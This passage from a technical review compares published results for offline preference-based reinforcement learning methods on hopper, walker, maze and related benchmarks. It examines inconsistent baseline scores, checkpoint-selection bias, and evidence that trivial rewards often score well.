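A tree with several steps is closer to a robot task than a one-step response is, and IPL and CPL also tended to peak early and then decline. The causes may differ, though, because a robot's policy also drifts into unfamiliar states as it runs, and CPL and DPPO use the weight $\lambda$ to stay near the data. DPO's win rate had almost no relation to how accurately its implicit reward classified preferences. If the same is true of robot policies, a user without a simulator can't rely on held-out labels to decide when to stop training.

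## How far the published results can be compared

Papers on offline preference learning often copy baseline scores from one another, which makes sense only if a method gets about the same score whoever runs it. The human labels that Kim and colleagues collected for the hopper and walker make it possible to check this, because at least four papers on direct methods used them with the same kinds of recordings and the same normalised score.

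| Direct method | Hopper medium-replay | Walker medium-replay | Hopper medium-expert | Walker medium-expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPPO | 93.1 | 74.9 | 107.8 | 106.4 | 95.6 |
| IPL | 73.6 | 59.9 | 74.5 | 108.5 | 79.1 |
| DPPO | 73.2 | 50.9 | 107.2 | 108.6 | 85.0 |
| CPL | 72.4 | 48.3 | 109.1 | 109.2 | 84.8 |

Taken at face value, OPPO is clearly the best of the four, DPPO and CPL are level, and IPL is last.

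### One baseline, several scores

All four papers compare their method with Preference Transformer followed by IQL, but they don't use the same figures for it. The next table lists different groups' results for that baseline, for a plain step-by-step reward model with IQL, and for IQL with the true reward. For Kostrikov and colleagues, it gives the figures that Kang and colleagues reprint.

| Method | Reported by | Hopper medium-replay | Walker medium-replay | Hopper medium-expert | Walker medium-expert | Average |
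|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer and IQL | Kim and colleagues | 84.5 | 71.3 | 69.0 | 110.1 | 83.7 |
| | An and colleagues | 59.7 | 43.3 | 67.8 | 109.8 | 70.2 |
| | Hejna and colleagues | 78.9 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 110.2 | 88.1 |
| Plain reward model and IQL | Kim and colleagues | 11.6 | 72.1 | 57.8 | 108.3 | 62.4 |
| | Hejna and Sadigh | 70.2 | 68.8 | 103.0 | 109.1 | 87.8 |
| | Hejna and colleagues | 60.2 | 71.6 | 88.6 | 99.9 | 80.1 |
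| IQL, true reward | Kostrikov and colleagues | 94.7 | 73.9 | 91.5 | 109.6 | 92.4 |
| | Kim and colleagues | 83.1 | 73.1 | 73.6 | 107.8 | 84.4 |
| | An and colleagues | 100.5 | 74.8 | 84.1 | 107.5 | 91.7 |

Preference Transformer's average varies by 18 points between sources, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst of the four direct methods. Whether a direct method beats it therefore depends on which source's figures are used. The next table shows each direct method's average lead, in points.

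| Direct method | Over Kim and colleagues' figures | Over An and colleagues' figures | Over Hejna and colleagues' figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPPO | +12 | +25 | +7 |
| IPL | −5 | +9 | −9 |
| DPPO | +1 | +15 | −3 |
| CPL | +1 | +15 | −3 |

DPPO and CPL have almost the same average, but DPPO scores 15 points above the two-stage baseline in the DPPO paper, while CPL scores 3 points below it in the CPL paper. Only OPPO leads in every column.

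The plain reward model varies even more. Its average ranges from 62.4 in its worst version, below IPL, DPPO and CPL, to 87.8 in its best, above all three. On hopper medium-expert, the gap between its scores of 57.8 and 103.0 is larger than almost any gain reported for that dataset in papers on direct methods.

### Labels, failed runs and checkpoints

Some of the disagreement arises because An and colleagues used only 100 of the 500 labels for walker medium-replay, having found that a smaller set was enough for reasonable performance. Their baseline scored 43.3 there, against 71.3 and 76.6 in other published results. DPPO learned from the same 100 labels, so the comparison inside their paper is fair, but neither score is comparable with scores from 500 labels. The number of labels can't explain the difference on hopper, where they used the full set and the baseline still scored 25 points below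 Kim and colleagues' figure.

IQL with the *true* reward scores from 83 to 101 on hopper medium-replay, a range that neither the labels nor the reward model can explain. Kang and colleagues report 94.7 in their experiments with scripted labels and 83.1 in those with human labels. OPPO scores 93.1, just below the first figure and well above the second. Over the four datasets, OPPO leads IQL with the true reward by about 11 points on Kim and colleagues' figures, but by only 3 or 4 on the other two sets of figures.

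Tuning matters too, but it probably doesn't fully explain Hejna and Sadigh's high scores with the plain reward model. In the CPL paper's human-label experiments, Hejna and colleagues used Kim and colleagues' own implementation of that baseline and got 60.2 on hopper medium-replay, where Kim and colleagues had reported 11.6.

The standard deviations suggest that some averages may combine successful runs with failed ones. Kim and colleagues' 11.6 comes from eight runs with a standard deviation of 30.3. One run at 87 and seven at about 1 would give almost exactly those numbers. Hejna and Sadigh's 70.2, from five runs with a standard deviation of 35.0, would fit four runs at 86 and one at 8. An and colleagues' 43.3 for Preference Transformer on the walker, with a standard deviation of 39.8, would fit three runs at 72 and two at zero. Other combinations would fit as well, but if these guesses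 are roughly right, the method either works or fails completely, and the average mostly reflects how many runs failed. Five runs are far too few to estimate a failure rate. Listing every run would let readers distinguish a method that is usually mediocre from one that is usually good but sometimes fails completely.

The number of runs also differs between papers. Kim and colleagues used eight, Hejna and Sadigh used five, as did An and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues used three. OPPO's small standard deviations on this benchmark, all below 2 on the hopper and walker, are reassuring, but a failure that happens in one run out of five would have about a 51% chance of not appearing in three runs.

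The results also depend on which policy is scored. Hejna and Sadigh reported the final policy's score on the human-label benchmark, to match Kim and colleagues, and the best point on the average learning curve in MetaWorld. They note that averaging each run's own best point is even more optimistic.

A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a policy stops improving early, and its measured score then varies around its true level with a standard deviation of 10, independently at each of 200 tests. With five runs:

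- scoring the final policy adds nothing on average;
- taking the best point on the average curve adds about 12 points;
- averaging each run's best point adds about 27.

In MetaWorld, Hejna and colleagues smoothed their curves over eight neighbouring checkpoints before taking the maximum, which would cut the 12 extra points to about 4. Taking the best checkpoint also adds more points for methods with noisier scores, so a two-stage method with erratic runs gains more than a steady direct method does. It loses that advantage when the comparison uses the final policy.

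### When any reward will do

Even a perfectly repeatable score may be a poor measure of the learned reward. Shin and colleagues took standard offline datasets and replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward, so that the rewards no longer distinguished good steps from bad ones. They tested four offline algorithms. The table shows raw, not normalised, returns for one of them, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), averaged over three seeds.

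| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 623 | 616 | 587 | 18 |
| Half-cheetah medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 |
| Half-cheetah medium-expert | 670 | 402 | 561 | −286 |
| Half-cheetah random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
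| Merging traffic, random data | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

On hopper medium-replay, training with a constant reward gave slightly better results than training with the true reward. On half-cheetah medium-replay, training with a zero reward kept 93% of the true reward's improvement over a random policy. A reward model could therefore be badly wrong on such a dataset without much effect on the final score.

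Like IQL's last step, AWR clones recorded actions with a weight that grows exponentially with their advantage. If every reward is zero, every advantage is zero and every weight is $e^0=1$, so AWR becomes plain behaviour cloning, which works well when the recordings are good.

Algorithms with a pessimistic critic can do better than cloning. Suppose all rewards are zero, but the critic subtracts 1 whenever the policy takes an unrecorded action. A recorded hop that leads to other well-recorded states is then worth 0. A recorded stumble into a posture where every available action is unrecorded is worth $-0.99$ at $\gamma=0.99$, because the penalty carries back to the action that led there. The policy therefore learns to avoid the stumble although no reward discourages it. Li and colleagues named this tendency the *survival instinct* in 2023. It produces a good policy when behaviour that stays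 within the data is also good, and Yang and colleagues cite it as their reason for avoiding D4RL in their main experiments.

Positive rewards also favor staying upright in the hopper task, because a fall ends the run. With a constant reward of 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted return is about 9.6 for falling after ten steps and 100 for never falling. This would explain why AWR did better with the average reward than with zero reward on all five hopper datasets that Shin and colleagues tested. On half-cheetah, where runs never end early, the average reward did better on only three of five. A learned reward can therefore help the hopper just by being positive. Two reward models that fit the labels equally well could give rewards of opposite sign, which might be one cause of the all-or-nothing runs.

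### How far the finding reaches

Shin and colleagues' table overstates the problem in some places, because AWR sometimes learned little even from the true reward. On half-cheetah medium-expert, its return of 670 is a normalised score of about 8, while IQL reached 85 in An and colleagues' experiments. On the hopper, AWR did only half as well with expert recordings as with medium ones (572 against 1,152). AWR did badly with every reward in these locomotion results, so they don't support Shin and colleagues' statement that a trivial reward often gives expert performance on expert data.

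The same caution applies to hopper medium-replay, which matters more because it is part of the human-label benchmark. With the true reward, AWR scores 1,046, or about 33 when normalised, which is close to the 27.6 that Kang and colleagues list for behaviour cloning. IQL scores between 83 and 101 with the same reward. With zero rewards, IQL also reduces to behaviour cloning, so it should score far below that range. Different releases of the D4RL data may account for some of the gap between AWR and IQL, but a bad reward does seem to lower scores on hopper medium-replay when the second stage is strong enough to benefit from a good one.

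Walker medium-expert is much less useful for comparing methods, because 12 of its 13 scores in the first two tables lie between 106 and 111. One of those 12 belongs to the plain reward model that scored 11.6 on hopper medium-replay. Averaging walker medium-expert with the other three datasets mostly makes the methods look more alike.

### Tasks that expose a bad reward

Shin and colleagues found that rewards matter most when the recordings are random or serve many different goals. They measured how much of the true reward's advantage is lost when the best trivial alternative replaces it, and kept tasks where the loss was about 20% or more. The loss was 87% and 86% in the two mazes, 58% in merging traffic, and 20% in half-cheetah with random data. They also kept a kitchen task with a listed loss of 25%, but the case for including it is weak because the rounded scores for true and zero rewards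 are both 0.3.

The mazes also separate better rewards from worse ones. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100, zero rewards score 10 in the small maze. Rewards learned there from at most 15 scripted labels scored 78 when the pairs were random and 94 when the algorithm chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed. On half-cheetah medium-replay, five ways of choosing the pairs all scored between 94 and 100, and zero rewards would score 93. Someone who tested only on half-cheetah would conclude that the choice of pairs hardly matters.

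Human labels also worked in the medium maze. Six participants each answered 100 comparisons, and the best way of selecting from their answers gave a return of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 34.5 for zero rewards.

An even stricter design uses one set of recordings for opposite goals. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random runs of a cart with a pole attached, each 200 steps long. In these runs, the pole swung clockwise in view for about 71 steps on average and counter-clockwise for about 72. Policies trained on preferences for clockwise swings produced them for 128 steps, and those trained on preferences for counter-clockwise swings produced them for 190. A method that made no use of the labels would learn the same policy both times and could not pass both tests. None of the hopper and walker datasets includes this check, but researchers could approximate it by reversing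 every label and testing whether the score falls sharply.

### Comparisons by other groups

Developers of a new method have more reason to tune it carefully than to tune its rivals, so comparisons between baselines in papers that propose something else are more informative. One is the MetaWorld test in *Listwise Reward Estimation*, where a plain reward model with IQL clearly beat both DPPO and IPL on data from online agents' training runs. However, that paper proposes its own two-stage method, so the comparison isn't neutral between the two families.

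Yang and colleagues compared two direct methods, DPPO and OPPO, with three two-stage methods on their 16 tasks with exploratory recordings. The two-stage methods were OPRL, LiRE and CLARIFY, a 2025 method that selects more informative comparisons. A two-stage method had the best score on 15 tasks. On the other, the walker's walking task, OPPO led by less than two points out of 1,000.

But unlike the direct methods, OPRL and CLARIFY could choose which pairs to have labelled, and they account for 13 of the 15 two-stage wins. LiRE, the remaining two-stage method, did better than DPPO on 12 of the 16 tasks but only matched OPPO, with eight wins each. LiRE beat OPPO on all the cheetah and maze tasks and lost to it on all the walker and quadruped ones. The 15 wins are therefore much weaker evidence for two-stage methods than they first appear, and are partly evidence for choosing good comparisons.

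Some of these tasks are also so hard that the baselines can't be ranked on them. On the walker running task, all five baselines scored between 89 and 96 out of 1,000, while FB-PbRL reached 504. Scores don't show the difference between good and bad rewards when no baseline learns much from the dataset, or when the dataset consists of near-perfect recordings.

The published averages also need checking. Yang and colleagues report an average of 200.9 for OPPO on the cheetah, just below DPPO's 202.3, but OPPO's four scores average 250.7, which puts it ahead of DPPO, the other direct method. They also give two averages for FB-PbRL on the walker, 762.9 in the main comparison and 794.5 in an ablation. This discrepancy doesn't change any ranking, because the next-best method in either table is more than 150 points behind.
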